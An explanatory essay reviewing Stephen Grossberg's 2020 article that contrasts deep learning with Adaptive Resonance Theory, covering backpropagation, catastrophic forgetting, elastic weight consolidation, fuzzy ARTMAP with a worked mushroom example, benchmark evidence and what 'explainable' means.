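# Stephen Grossberg's "A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence" (2020)

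## What does the article argue, and what does it hold against deep learning?

Stephen Grossberg's *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020) is a review article that compares two approaches to machine learning. Deep learning uses the many-layered neural networks behind most of today's AI. Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART) is a theory of how brains learn to recognise objects and events, and also a family of algorithms for engineers. Grossberg argues that deep learning is unreliable, because it can abruptly lose what it has learned, and untrustworthy, because nobody knows what its predictions are based on. He argues that ART has neither problem.

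ART is Grossberg's own theory. He introduced it in 1976 and has worked on it since at Boston University, with Gail Carpenter among others. The International Neural Network Society, of which he was founding president, dates his first neural-network models to 1957–58, when he was a student at Dartmouth College. So he is a party to the dispute, and much of the work the review cites in ART's favour is by him and his collaborators.

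The journal *Frontiers in Neurorobotics* published the article on 25 June 2020, in a collection on explainable AI, the effort to build systems whose decisions people can understand. The editors' announcement for the collection described deep learning as "easy to fool" and unable to explain its decisions, and Grossberg starts from that description. He reports no new experiments. The case against deep learning takes up the first few pages. The rest summarises decades of earlier models, starting with ART and continuing with models of seeing and hearing, emotion and motivation, and reaching and speaking. It ends with SOVEREIGN, an architecture that joins several of these models into one design for a mobile agent.

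### How backpropagation trains a network

Most of Grossberg's criticisms of deep learning concern backpropagation, the method by which deep networks learn. He explains it with a circuit diagram that Carpenter published in 1989, which shows a network with three levels of units. Each unit in the middle level multiplies each signal from the input level by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped function $f$. The output units do the same with the signals from the middle level. Grossberg calls a learned connection weight a long-term memory (LTM) trace and the momentary activity of a network's cells a short-term memory (STM) trace.

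Training begins when a teacher supplies the correct output. For each output unit $k$, with total input $x_k$, actual output $S_k$ and target $b_k$, the algorithm computes an error:

$$\delta_k = f'(x_k)\,(b_k - S_k)$$

It then works backwards to decide how much each middle unit $j$ contributed to the errors:

$$\delta_j = f'(x_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

A middle unit with a large connection weight $w_{jk}$ to a badly wrong output receives a large share of the error. Every weight then shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats with the next example.

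Grossberg objects to three features of this procedure. First, it needs labelled data. At least in its classical form, a teacher must supply the right answer on every trial. Second, it is slow. In *Explainable and Reliable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), a lecture based on the article, he says it may need hundreds or thousands of passes through the data, whereas a person can see a face once and remember it for a long time. Third, speeding the algorithm up would be dangerous. If each trial removed the whole error, new learning could massively recode earlier learning that was still correct.

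Grossberg's remaining complaint about the procedure is weight transport. The second equation multiplies the errors by $w_{jk}$, the weights of the forward connections, although the errors travel backward. The operation is "non-local" because it needs these weights where the learning happens, and nothing in the circuit carries them there. This counts against backpropagation as an account of the brain. It is less clearly a problem for engineering, since a computer can look up any weight in memory.

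### Forgetting, and the charge of unreliability

Grossberg treats catastrophic forgetting as the most consequential charge against deep learning. He takes it from the psychology of the late 1980s by way of a review by the psychologist Robert French. That review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), describes the experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that made the problem known. They taught a backpropagation network the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then taught it the 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new material and to 1% after ten, and by the fifteenth trial it got none of them right. People given a comparable task, with pairs of words and nonsense syllables, forget the older pairs gradually.

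French traces the problem to the single shared set of weights that holds all of a network's knowledge. Sharing weights makes such networks useful because it lets them generalise from old examples to new ones, but it also means that learning anything new disturbs everything old. Every possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a landscape. Learning the first sums brings the network to a point that suits them, and learning the next sums moves it to another point, which may be useless for the first. The landscape has cliffs, so even a short move can do great damage. Grossberg adds that the algorithm cannot selectively protect earlier learning that is still useful.

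Grossberg states the danger more broadly than French does, writing that an unpredictable part of the memory can collapse during any trial while a network is learning a large database. French writes that the collapse happens "under certain circumstances", and in the experiments it happens when training on one body of material stops and training on another begins. French also reports that mixing old items with the new ones reduces the damage. Elsewhere Grossberg stays much closer to the evidence, saying that forgetting can occur in any algorithm that adjusts shared weights to fit the current batch of data while ignoring past batches.

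Grossberg argues that deep learning does not solve what he named the stability-plasticity dilemma, the problem of how a person or machine can learn quickly throughout its lifetime without losing old knowledge. He therefore calls deep learning "in this sense, unreliable".

Grossberg also objects that deep learning has no counterpart to attention. In his account of the brain, cells compete and receive expectations from higher levels, and this fast activity selects the features that matter in the present situation and suppresses the rest. In deep learning, he argues, past experience is stored only as changes to the weights, and every new input passes through all of them unselectively. He even denies that deep networks compute short-term memory (STM) patterns at all, which seems odd given that the units at every level of Carpenter's diagram have activities. His reason is that signals flow only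 forward when the network makes a prediction, so the activities never interact in a way that would let the network pick out some features and suppress others.

### Elastic weight consolidation and the "epicycles"

Researchers had been trying to cure catastrophic forgetting for thirty years by 2020, and Grossberg picks one recent attempt as typical. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which slows down learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. After the network has learned task A, the program estimates an importance $F_i$ for each weight. While the network learns task B, it minimises

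$$E(w) = E_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

where $E_B$ is the error on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of a weight, and $a_i$ is the value it had at the end of task A. The added term works like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value. Important weights get stiff springs and unimportant ones get slack springs, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

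Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network lost the ability to do the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it could do both. They then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, where playing every game at human level or better would give a total score of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With it, the agents learned several games, though they did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each.

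Grossberg objects that deep learning works off-line and in batches, relies on quantities not locally available, and needs extensive external supervision. He writes of an "omniscient observer" who must have access to many learning trials at once to compute the probabilities in Bayes' rule.

The complaint about off-line work is roughly fair, since EWC computes its importances when training switches from one task to another and does not update them as learning proceeds. The charge that it relies on an omniscient observer is harder to support. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use Bayes' rule to justify the penalty, but they say that the full calculation is intractable and replace it with an approximation. The program computes $F_i$, which needs only first derivatives of the kind that backpropagation already provides. In the digit experiments, the network was not trained on a task's data again after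 that task ended.

Both sides are partly right about whether elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is local. Its penalty for changing a weight depends only on the weight, its old value and its importance, all of which could be stored at the connection itself. But the derivatives come from backpropagation, so any problem with weight transport also applies to EWC.

The charge of external supervision is fair for the digit experiments, where the researchers decided when each task began and ended, and for $\lambda$, which they tuned by trial and error. It is much less fair for the Atari experiments, where the system inferred which game it was playing and giving it the correct label improved the scores only modestly. Grossberg does not mention this. He also omits a weakness that Kirkpatrick and colleagues report themselves, which is that their approximation understates the uncertainty about which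 weights are unimportant.

He grants that such methods may partly relieve the problem, and still calls them "epicycles", after the extra circles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's earth-centred model to make it fit the sky. He applies the word equally to evolutionary algorithms that give different tasks different modules, and to a scheme in which simulated chemical signals confine learning to one part of a network. His point is that all of them compensate for a learning rule that overwrites by default. A later replication gives some idea of what the compensation costs. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC significantly reduced forgetting on two sets of digit tasks and made the network slightly worse at learning new ones. That is a trade between stability and plasticity, on better terms than before,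 where Grossberg wants no trade at all. Whether that is a reasonable thing to want depends on ART. In his comparison ART has the place of the Copernican model, the better theory that makes epicycles unnecessary. (Copernicus in fact still used them, and it was Kepler's elliptical orbits that did away with them.)

### Predictions without a known basis

Grossberg calls deep learning untrustworthy for different reasons. Even when a deep network predicts correctly, he writes, we don't know the basis of the prediction or whether the network will be right about related data. He concludes that its predictions "cannot be trusted" and that nobody should rely on it with confidence for urgent medical or financial decisions. He supports this briefly, citing the editors' description of deep learning as a black box and pointing to the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

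In the lecture, Grossberg pairs "untrustworthiness" with being unexplainable and "unreliability" with catastrophic forgetting, but a few slides later he concludes from forgetting alone that deep learning is neither reliable nor trustworthy. The two problems should be kept separate. A network that its makers train once and then freeze cannot forget anything, but the argument about explanation still applies to it in full. Conversely, a cure for forgetting would leave the predictions as opaque as before. Slow learning, the need for labels and weight transport bear on what training requires and on whether brains could work this way, but by themselves they don't show that deep learning is unreliable or untrustworthy.

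Grossberg also infers that deep learning is untrustworthy because its predictions are unexplained. This assumes, without argument, that trusting a prediction requires knowing the grounds for it. Someone who is satisfied with a long record of correct predictions can accept everything he says about black boxes and still use one. His remark about related data is a partial answer, since a good record on one kind of case may not carry over to another.

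### Seventeen differences, and Hinton's remark

Grossberg had been making much of this case for over thirty years. He compared ART with backpropagation in *Competitive Learning* (1987), and he traces to *Nonlinear neural networks* (1988) a list of 17 differences between them, which the 2020 article reprints as short contrasts. They fall into four groups, though the grouping is not his:

- Five concern the conditions of learning. ART learns in real time, with or without a teacher, from arbitrary data in a world that keeps changing, and for as long as each item requires. Backpropagation needs off-line training, labels, a stable and controlled environment, data with suitable statistics, and trials of fixed length.
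- Three concern memory. ART stabilises its own learning, never has to stop, and can learn fast as well as slowly.
- Five concern feedback from higher levels to lower ones, including learned expectations, attention, and learning from a match where backpropagation learns from a mismatch.
- Four concern search: ART tests hypotheses, goes directly to the best match, adjusts how strict it is, and discovers rules, where backpropagation passively filters its input and can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

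Several of the 17 items overlap, and none is directly about explanation. The article adds the demand that networks explain their predictions to an older criticism of how they learn.

Grossberg also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop both backpropagation and deep learning. Hinton told the news site Axios in September 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and Grossberg quotes him as advising researchers to "throw it all away and start over". The extract from the interview in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) has "start again" instead. It also reports that other scientists at a conference still saw a core role for backpropagation.

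Grossberg says Hinton spoke as he did "perhaps" because the core problems remained unsolved. In the passage Grossberg quotes, Hinton gives narrower reasons: he did not think the brain works this way, and did not think learning should need so much labelled data. He does not mention forgetting or explanation there. Hinton also expected that progress would probably require entirely new methods, and put his hopes in some graduate student who distrusted everything he had said. Grossberg replies in the lecture, "We do not have to start over!" He says ART solved the problems in the 1970s and 1980s.

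## How does Adaptive Resonance Theory learn without overwriting what it knows?

An ART network sorts its inputs into categories. Each category has its own weights, which store a prototype of the inputs that belong to it. When an input arrives, the network picks the most promising category and compares the input with its prototype. If the two agree well enough, the network updates the prototype. If they don't, it leaves that category unchanged and tries another. If no category fits, it starts a new one. So an input can change an existing category only if it resembles that category's prototype.

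### The cycle

In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) set out the cycle that Grossberg still describes in 2020. The cycle runs between a level of feature detectors, $F_1$, and a level of categories, $F_2$. A third part, the orienting system, responds when the two levels don't match.

1. An input pattern $I$ produces a pattern of activity $X$ across the feature detectors. The input also excites the orienting system, but $X$ inhibits it and keeps it quiet.
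2. The feature detectors send signals to the categories through learned weights. The categories compete, and in the usual design the one with the largest total input wins and suppresses the others.
3. The winning category sends signals back down through learned weights of their own. These carry its prototype $V$, the features that the network expects a member of the category to have.
4. Feature detectors that receive both the input and the expectation stay active. Those that receive only the input fall silent. The activity that survives, $X^*$, is the critical feature pattern.
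5. The orienting system compares $X^*$ with the input, and the result is either resonance or reset.

Search for another category begins when

$$\rho > \frac{|X^*|}{|I|}$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of features in the input, $|X^*|$ is the number of those features that the prototype confirms, and $\rho$ is the vigilance, a number from 0 to 1. The rule holds because the input excites the orienting system with strength $\rho|I|$, the matched features inhibit it with strength $|X^*|$, and the system fires when excitation exceeds inhibition. If an input has ten features and the prototype confirms seven, the ratio is 0.7, so a network accepts the category if its vigilance is 0.6 but rejects it if its vigilance is 0.8.

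After a rejection, the orienting system sends a burst of arousal to the category level. This reset shuts off the winning category for as long as the input lasts. It also removes that category's expectation, so the full pattern $X$ returns and a different category wins. The search continues until a category passes the test or the network reaches an unused one. An unused category always passes because its downward weights all start large and therefore match any input.

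When a category passes, the two levels keep each other active long enough for the weights to change. This mutual activity is the resonance in the theory's name. The weights change more slowly than the search runs, so categories rejected during the search keep their old weights. The chosen category learns $X^*$ rather than the whole input, so its prototype gains no new features from the input and loses any that the input lacks. Over time the prototype shrinks towards the features the category's members share.

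Because the test uses a ratio, the same disagreement can count as important between simple patterns and as noise between complex ones. Carpenter and Grossberg compare two pairs of patterns. In each pair, the patterns differ in one feature, but those in the first pair have three features and those in the second have 31. The ratio is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.97 for the second. With vigilance at 0.8, the network would put the first pair in separate categories and the second pair in the same one.

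### Two simulations

Grossberg illustrates this with two older simulations of ART 1, the earliest ART network, whose input features are either present or absent. One shows the effect of vigilance. The network received the letters of the alphabet as unlabeled patterns of black and white pixels and learned at full speed. After the first 20 letters, it had formed four categories with vigilance set to 0.5 and nine with vigilance set to 0.8. At 0.5, the first category included A, B, C and D, and its prototype lost pixels as letters were added. At 0.8, C didn't match the prototype formed from A and B closely enough, so the network created a new category for it.

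The network groups letters by the pixels they share, and somebody has to decide how fine the groups should be, so neither result is the right one. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, observe that ART users have to choose the vigilance instead of the number of clusters.

The other simulation is about forgetting. Carpenter and Grossberg removed the top-down expectations from the network and repeatedly presented four patterns in the order ABCAD, where A contains all the features of B, C and D. In every round, category 1 coded A the first time it appeared and category 2 coded it the second time. This switching happens because a category that has learned a small pattern can win the competition for a larger one. Without a top-down expectation, the category's weights then grow to fit the larger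 pattern, and the category loses the small one. Carpenter and Grossberg also gave rules for constructing infinitely many lists that cause the same failure. When they restored top-down matching, the categories became stable, because a prototype could then lose features but never gain them.

Grossberg presents this experiment as showing how expectations prevent catastrophic forgetting. It does show that ART 1 needs its top-down matching. But removing that matching leaves a competitive-learning network with no labels or error signal, so the experiment doesn't test a backpropagation network, which learns by a different rule. The network also fails in a different way from McCloskey and Cohen's, which forgot old sums after training on them stopped. Here the network is shown pattern A repeatedly and never assigns it a stable category.

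### The equations of fuzzy ARTMAP

ART 1 cannot handle a measurement such as 0.4. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) removed this limit by taking the smaller of two patterns' values for each feature, where ART 1 takes the features that both patterns have. Fuzzy ARTMAP joins two Fuzzy ART networks, one for the inputs and one for the answers, and learns which input categories predict which answers. In Grossberg's examples, it links pictures of objects to their names, or a patient's symptoms, treatments and test results to the length of a hospital stay. For ordinary classification, a list of labels can replace the second network.

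Grossberg leaves the equations out of his article, but they are short. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, still use them in this form. An input $x$ has $d$ features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Complement coding adds to each value its difference from 1:

$$I = (x,\; 1-x), \qquad |I| = d$$

The vertical bars now mean the sum of a vector's entries, which is the same for every complement-coded input. Complement coding records how far each feature is present and how far it is absent. Without it, the weights can shrink toward zero and the network can create far too many categories.

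Each category $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$, whose entries all start at 1. The network picks the category with the highest choice value:

$$T_j = \frac{|I \wedge w_j|}{\alpha + |w_j|}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means taking the smaller of the two values in each position, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The chosen category must then pass the match test:

$$\frac{|I \wedge w_j|}{|I|} \ge \rho$$

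This is the article's inequality turned round, with $|I \wedge w_j|$ in the place of $|X^*|$. If the category passes, fast learning sets its weights to

$$w_j^{\text{new}} = I \wedge w_j^{\text{old}}$$

The weights of each category describe a box. The first half of $w_j$ gives the lowest value of each feature that the category has accepted, and 1 minus the second half gives the highest. These bounds form a rectangle when there are two features and a higher-dimensional box when there are more. Learning stretches the box just far enough to include the new input. The match value equals $1 - L/d$, where $L$ is the total side length of the stretched box. Vigilance therefore limits the size of the box, and Brito da Silva and colleagues show that $L$ can never exceed $d(1-\rho)$.

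Carpenter and colleagues describe fuzzy ART as an algorithm rather than a "locally defined neural model", and published a neural-network version separately. This matters a little because Grossberg criticizes deep learning for depending on non-local operations.

### A worked example

Suppose a network learns to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms by two measurements, with vigilance set to 0.7. The first mushroom measures (0.2, 0.3) and is edible. The network has no categories yet, so it creates one whose weights equal the mushroom's coded form, (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7), and whose box is a single point.

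The second mushroom measures (0.4, 0.5) and is also edible. Its coded form is (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5). Taking the smaller value in each position gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5), which adds up to 1.6. Dividing by $|I| = 2$ gives a match of 0.8, which is enough. The category takes these four numbers as its new weights, and its box now runs from 0.2 to 0.4 on the first measurement and from 0.3 to 0.5 on the second.

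The third mushroom measures (0.5, 0.4) and is poisonous. The only category matches it at 0.75, which again exceeds the vigilance of 0.7, so the network wrongly predicts "edible". The error triggers match tracking, which raises the vigilance to just above 0.75. The category now fails the test, the search resumes, and the network creates a new category for "poisonous". The vigilance returns to 0.7 before the next input.

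Without match tracking, the user would have to choose between low vigilance, which groups different things together, and high vigilance, which wastes memory on needless distinctions. In *Fuzzy ARTMAP* (1992), Carpenter, Grossberg and colleagues called their compromise the minimax learning rule, under which the network keeps categories as general as it can and gives up only as much generality as it must to correct an error.

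The first box can be read as a rule: IF the first measurement is between 0.2 and 0.4 AND the second is between 0.3 and 0.5, THEN the mushroom is edible. Grossberg calls fuzzy ARTMAP explainable mainly in this sense. Anyone can look up the rule at any stage of training and see how much variation it allows, but no one can read a comparable rule directly off the weights of a deep network.

The rule doesn't cover inputs outside the boxes, though. A mushroom that measures (0.45, 0.45) lies outside both, but the network still classifies it as edible because, with a small $\alpha$, the first category has the higher choice value (about 0.97 against 0.95). To predict the network's output, a user needs all the boxes and the formula that ranks them. The rules also get longer as the number of features grows. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each rule would have 784 conditions, one per pixel.

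### What stability guarantees

Brito da Silva and colleagues define stability by two conditions. A prototype never returns to an earlier value once it has changed, and an endless stream of inputs produces only a finite number of categories. Fuzzy ART meets the first condition because it updates each weight by taking the smaller of two values, which can never raise the weight. Each weight starts at 1 and can only fall, but not below 0, so it must settle. Carpenter and colleagues report that with fast learning and a finite set of inputs, the weights settle after a single presentation of each input.

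That guarantee is stronger for the weights than for the network's answers, as a fourth mushroom shows. It measures (0.35, 0.5) and is poisonous, but it falls inside the edible box. Match tracking therefore rejects the edible category, and the search moves to the poisonous one, which matches at 0.875 and expands to include the new mushroom. The poisonous box now runs from 0.35 to 0.5 on the first measurement and from 0.4 to 0.5 on the second, so the second mushroom, at (0.4, 0.5), lies inside both boxes. When two boxes contain an input, the choice formula favours the smaller, which here is the poisonous one. The network now classifies the second mushroom as poisonous, although it had learned that this mushroom was edible and no weight in the edible category has changed.

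So ART can lose a correct answer. The loss is confined to the region where the boxes overlap, which is far less than losing all 17 sums at once. Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Deep ARTMAP*, call ART algorithms "typically immune" to catastrophic forgetting, and that seems about right. But repairing the loss would require seeing the second mushroom again, which takes another pass through the data and a third category. Carpenter and colleagues report that fuzzy ARTMAP needed five passes to learn one benchmark, still far fewer than the twenty thousand that backpropagation needed.

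### The costs

The most obvious drawback is that weights only shrink, so a box that has stretched to include a faulty measurement cannot contract again. Carpenter and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which a category forms at full speed but changes slowly afterwards. If the later learning rate is 0.1, an odd input moves the edge of the box only a tenth of the way, and moving the edge further takes repeated evidence. The network loses some of its fast learning as a result.

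The number of categories also grows. If somebody mislabels a mushroom from the middle of the edible box, match tracking treats the label as correct and finds or creates a category that agrees with it. The basic algorithm has no step for deleting a category, so it stores the mistake as firmly as everything else. Carpenter (1996), in *Distributed learning, recognition, and prediction by ART and ARTMAP neural networks*, wrote that this growth "limits the useful domain" of networks that learn fast and choose a single category for each input.

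The result can also depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose the network is trained on the first three mushrooms again, starting with the poisonous one at (0.5, 0.4). The edible one at (0.2, 0.3) matches the poisonous category at 0.8, and match tracking leads the network to create a new category for it. The next input is the edible mushroom at (0.4, 0.5). The poisonous category wins the competition with a match of 0.9, but the prediction is wrong, so the vigilance rises to just above 0.9. The edible category matches at only 0.8, which is too low, so the network creates a third category, whereas the original order produced two.

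One way around this is to train several networks on different orderings of the training data and combine their predictions by voting. Carpenter reports that this improves accuracy, but the user then has to read several sets of rules instead of one.

### Can many units share a code?

These drawbacks arise because ART limits weight sharing by letting only the winning category learn. This avoids most of the interference that French blamed on shared weights, but it also gives up some of the benefits of sharing. Carpenter described the tradeoff in 1996. Fast learning is stable when a single unit wins, but noisy data then produce too many categories. A code shared across many units, as in networks trained by backpropagation, tolerates noise and stores knowledge compactly, but fast learning makes the network forget.

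Carpenter's distributed ART was an attempt to have both. Several category units can be partly active at once, and each learns in proportion to its activity. The difficulty is that a slightly active unit might lose a little of its memory on every trial until nothing was left. In most networks, the signal along a connection is the unit's activity $y$ multiplied by the weight $w$, so it stays above zero however small the two become, and the weight keeps eroding. Carpenter replaced the weight with a threshold $\tau$, which corresponds to $1-w$, and made the signal

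$$\max(0,\; y - \tau)$$

If a unit has activity 0.5 and a connection has threshold 0.6, the signal is zero and learning does not change the connection. With an ordinary weight of 0.4, the signal would be 0.2 and learning could change the connection. Thresholds can only rise, just as the weights in fuzzy ART can only fall. When a single unit wins, the new network does exactly what fuzzy ART does.

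Carpenter also had to rearrange the network. In standard ART, the matched pattern feeds back up to the categories and confirms the choice that produced it. With a distributed code, this confirmation can fail, so distributed ART sends the input directly to the categories and uses the matching level only to check whether the match is good enough.

Carpenter concludes that this design allows fast learning with a shared code and without catastrophic forgetting. Her analysis of the learning rules, with small numerical examples, establishes that the thresholds settle and that weakly active units keep their memories. But the fourth mushroom lost its neighbour's label even though the neighbour's category did not change, and settled thresholds do not rule that out either. More than twenty years later, Brito da Silva and colleagues still listed distributed representations and dependence on input order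 among ART's open problems.

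## How strong is the evidence for ART and the related brain models?

Grossberg supports ART with benchmark studies and a list of more than thirty engineering uses, from radar signals and nuclear power plants to sorting gladiolus plants. He also cites experiments on people and animals whose results his brain models reproduce. He never compares ART with a modern deep network on the same data. The list shows that many engineers have found ART worth trying, but deep learning has a long list too, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well ART did in particular cases and what the alternatives were.

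### The mushroom test

Grossberg cites one benchmark in response to a rival method that uses simulated chemical signals. He complains that the method seems to have been tested only on a simple foraging task, in which some food is nutritious and some is poisonous. He counters that ARTMAP, the forerunner of fuzzy ARTMAP, can tell edible mushrooms from very similar poisonous ones without catastrophic forgetting.

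Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1991), in *ARTMAP*, ran that test on 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, each with 22 features such as odour, cap colour and habitat. They trained the network on a random sample and tested it on the rest. In one condition it had to answer "edible" or "poisonous" every time. In a more cautious condition, with vigilance at 0.7, it gave no answer when no category matched well enough. These are averages over ten runs:

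| Training examples | Forced to answer: correct | Categories | Cautious: correct | Cautious: wrong | Cautious: no answer | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.1% | 1–5 | 41.1% | 0.4% | 58.5% | 3–5 |
| 125 | 95.6% | 5–14 | 83.1% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 33–37 |
| 500 | 98.4% | 9–22 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 48–64 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 7–18 | 99.4% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 53–66 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 11–22 | 100% | 0% | 0.02% | 61–73 |

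The test used two concept-learning programs from the late 1980s for comparison. STAGGER levelled off at 95% accuracy after 1,000 examples, and HILLARY did about as well. Neither was a backpropagation network, so the test provides little evidence about backpropagation, the method Grossberg criticises.

The cautious condition is more relevant to people who pick mushrooms. After 125 examples, the network that had to answer was wrong 4.4% of the time. The cautious network, which could decline to answer, was wrong only 0.7% of the time, but it left about one mushroom in six unclassified. Declining to answer when an input is unfamiliar gives people some reason to trust a system, whether or not they can read its rules.

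But the mushrooms are an easy test. The data describe hypothetical specimens, using combinations of features that a field guide allows for 23 species, so a few thousand training examples probably include some very similar to nearly everything in the test set. Very short rules also classify the mushrooms accurately. The documentation for the data, Schlimmer's *Mushroom Database* (1987), includes a 1997 note by the researcher Wlodzislaw Duch with a rule that is right 98.52% of the time: a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almond, anise or nothing. All 120 mistakes are poisonous mushrooms classified as edible. Adding three more short rules from the note raises the accuracy on the whole data set to 100%.

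The documentation credits these rules to papers on extracting logic from backpropagation networks. So on a problem this simple, researchers could get readable rules from the kind of network that Grossberg calls unexplainable, and they needed fewer rules than ARTMAP used categories.

### Aircraft parts and medical records

The Boeing system is better evidence of practical value. In *An Industrial Application to Neural Networks to Reusable Design*, Wunsch, Escobedo and colleagues showed that an ART 1 network could group aircraft parts into families and then find the family most similar to a new part. They generated the inputs, bit maps of each part's features, directly from computer-aided designs. The system was meant to let engineers reuse an existing design instead of drawing a new one.

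A local newspaper, the Journal American (1991), reported that the software could then examine only simple two-dimensional drawings of small parts. By the time Smith, Escobedo and colleagues (1997) published *A deployed engineering design retrieval system using neural networks*, Boeing had a version in production that also accepted three-dimensional representations. Grossberg writes that such systems include millions of parts and that Boeing used them in designing the 777.

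Companies don't usually put a system into production unless it is useful to them. But the Journal American described engineers checking the suggested parts by eye, and at that stage they could dismiss a bad suggestion with a glance at a screen. Success at this task doesn't show that anyone could rely on the network without checking its suggestions, or that another way of grouping similar parts would have done worse.

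Medical records are harder, partly because two patients can have identical test results but different outcomes. The original match tracking cannot store both cases. If a category matches the second patient's record perfectly but predicts the wrong outcome, match tracking raises the vigilance above 1, so no category can pass. Carpenter and Markuzon (1998), in *ARTMAP-IC and Medical Diagnosis*, changed the search to cope better with sparse or inconsistent data. They also let several categories contribute to a prediction and took account of how many training cases each category had coded.

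They tested this version on records of diabetes, breast cancer, heart disease and gall bladder removal, and found that the new search rule saved memory without losing performance. That comparison is between two versions of ARTMAP, and a result from 1998 doesn't show how either would perform against the deep networks of 2020. The change also makes predictions harder to explain, because when several categories contribute to a prediction, no single IF-THEN rule explains it.

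### The brain models

Grossberg makes much bolder claims for ART as a theory of the brain. He writes that it has explained and predicted more data than any other available theory of how brains learn to recognise and predict events, and that later experiments have supported all of its basic hypotheses. He cites five reviews in support, all his own, which count for less than a favourable review by somebody with a competing theory would.

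The related models cover many brain functions. In FACADE, a model of three-dimensional vision, the brain completes the boundaries of objects, and colour and brightness then fill them in at different depths. MOTIVATOR models how a neutral signal, such as a light that regularly comes before food, acquires emotional value and begins to guide attention and action. SOVEREIGN combines vision, emotion, planning and movement in one design, and in simulations it learned efficient routes to a goal in a virtual environment.

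VITE, short for Vector Integration to Endpoint, is a model of reaching that Daniel Bullock and Grossberg published in 1988. It is simple enough to state in full. Let $T$ be the position the hand should reach, $P$ its present position, and $D = T - P$ the difference vector. The position then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = [D]^+\,G$$

where $[D]^+$ is $D$ with any negative values set to zero, and $G$ is a "GO signal" that sets the speed. When $P$ reaches $T$, the difference is zero and the arm stops.

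Suppose one muscle must contract by 10 units and another by 5. The first starts at twice the speed of the second, and at every moment both have completed the same fraction of their contraction, so the movement stays coordinated. Doubling $G$ makes both contract twice as fast without changing the path of the hand.

The evidence for VITE includes recordings that Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues made in 1982 from the motor cortex of a reaching monkey. In a simulated reach, the model's difference vector follows a curve shaped much like the recorded activity. Grossberg adds that VITE reproduces many other results with the same parameters, which strengthens the evidence because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. But the recordings are six years older than the model, so here it explains a known result rather than predicting a new one. The similarity also doesn't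 prove that the recorded cells compute $T - P$.

### What "explainable" means

Grossberg calls nearly every part of these models explainable, but the word's meaning changes over the article. For fuzzy ARTMAP, it means that a user can read the learned rules. For ART in general, it means that someone can inspect a critical feature pattern to see which features a category attends to. For the models of vision, emotion and movement, it means that a scientist could, in principle, match a model variable to brain recordings.

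Readable rules are the best reason to trust a decision, because people can check them for errors. In Grossberg's hospital example, a doctor who reads the rule behind a predicted length of stay can notice that it depends on an irrelevant test or covers patients unlike the one being treated.

The mushroom runs show that such a rule can fall far short of explaining the facts. Carpenter and colleagues print the categories from two networks, each trained on a different sample of 125 examples. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 96.4% and 96.0%, but one had nine categories and the other four, and they shared only one. Each set of rules correctly describes its own network, but a reader who wants to know what makes a mushroom poisonous gets two different answers.

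In the network with nine categories, the features of one poisonous category were also a subset of the features of an edible one, so every mushroom that fits the edible rule fits the poisonous rule too.

A list of attended features is of limited help in explaining a prediction, because it shows what the members of a category have in common, which need not be what makes the prediction correct. Grossberg writes that the critical features are those that contribute to accurate predictions. Yet all nine categories specified a partial veil, so that feature could not help to distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Only two of the nine specified an odour, although odour alone gives the right answer for more than 98% of the mushrooms. Poisonous mushrooms can have a foul, fishy, spicy or other smell, so a category that includes more than one smell loses odour from its prototype.

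A model's match to brain recordings gives hardly any reason to trust its decisions. Grossberg calls certain cells in MOTIVATOR explainable because their activity would correlate closely with a particular sight or reward. A scientist can learn from such a correlation what a cell responds to, but not whether the resulting choice is sensible. People's brain activity can be measured too, and they still often make bad decisions. By Grossberg's standard, a deep network would also be explainable, since a researcher can record any of its units and see which inputs excite it.

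VITE is a partial exception. An engineer who builds it into a robot can read the difference vector before the arm moves and stop a dangerous movement. But the engineer can't learn from the vector why the robot chose its target.

### How many rules can anyone read?

An explanation fails if it contains too many rules to follow. To reduce the number, Carpenter and Tan (1993), in *Rule Extraction, Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Medical Databases*, gave each category a confidence score and deleted those that scored below a threshold. On the Pima diabetes data, the pruned networks were about a third of the original size and predicted better. Rounding the remaining weights to a few levels then made the rules easier to understand but slightly less accurate. So on a small medical dataset, removing rules can make a model both more accurate and easier for a doctor to follow.

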